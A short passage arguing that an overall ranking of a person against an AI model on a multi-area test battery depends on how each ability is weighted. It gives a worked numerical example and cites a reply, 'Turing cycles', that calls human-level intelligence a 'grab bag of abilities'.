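A single overall ranking depends on the weight given to each ability, as the total on the ten-area battery did, and changing the weights can reverse the order. Suppose a person scores 60 on law and 90 on memory, and a model scores 90 on law and 10 on memory. With equal weights, the person averages 75 and the model 50. If law counts for 80% of the total, the person gets 66 and the model 74. The model moves ahead once law counts for more than about 73%, and further testing of either cannot determine the right weight. *Turing cycles*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so that the answer to their title question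 may be yes in one sense and no in another. An employer filling a particular job can choose weights that suit it, but those weights would not suit every other job.
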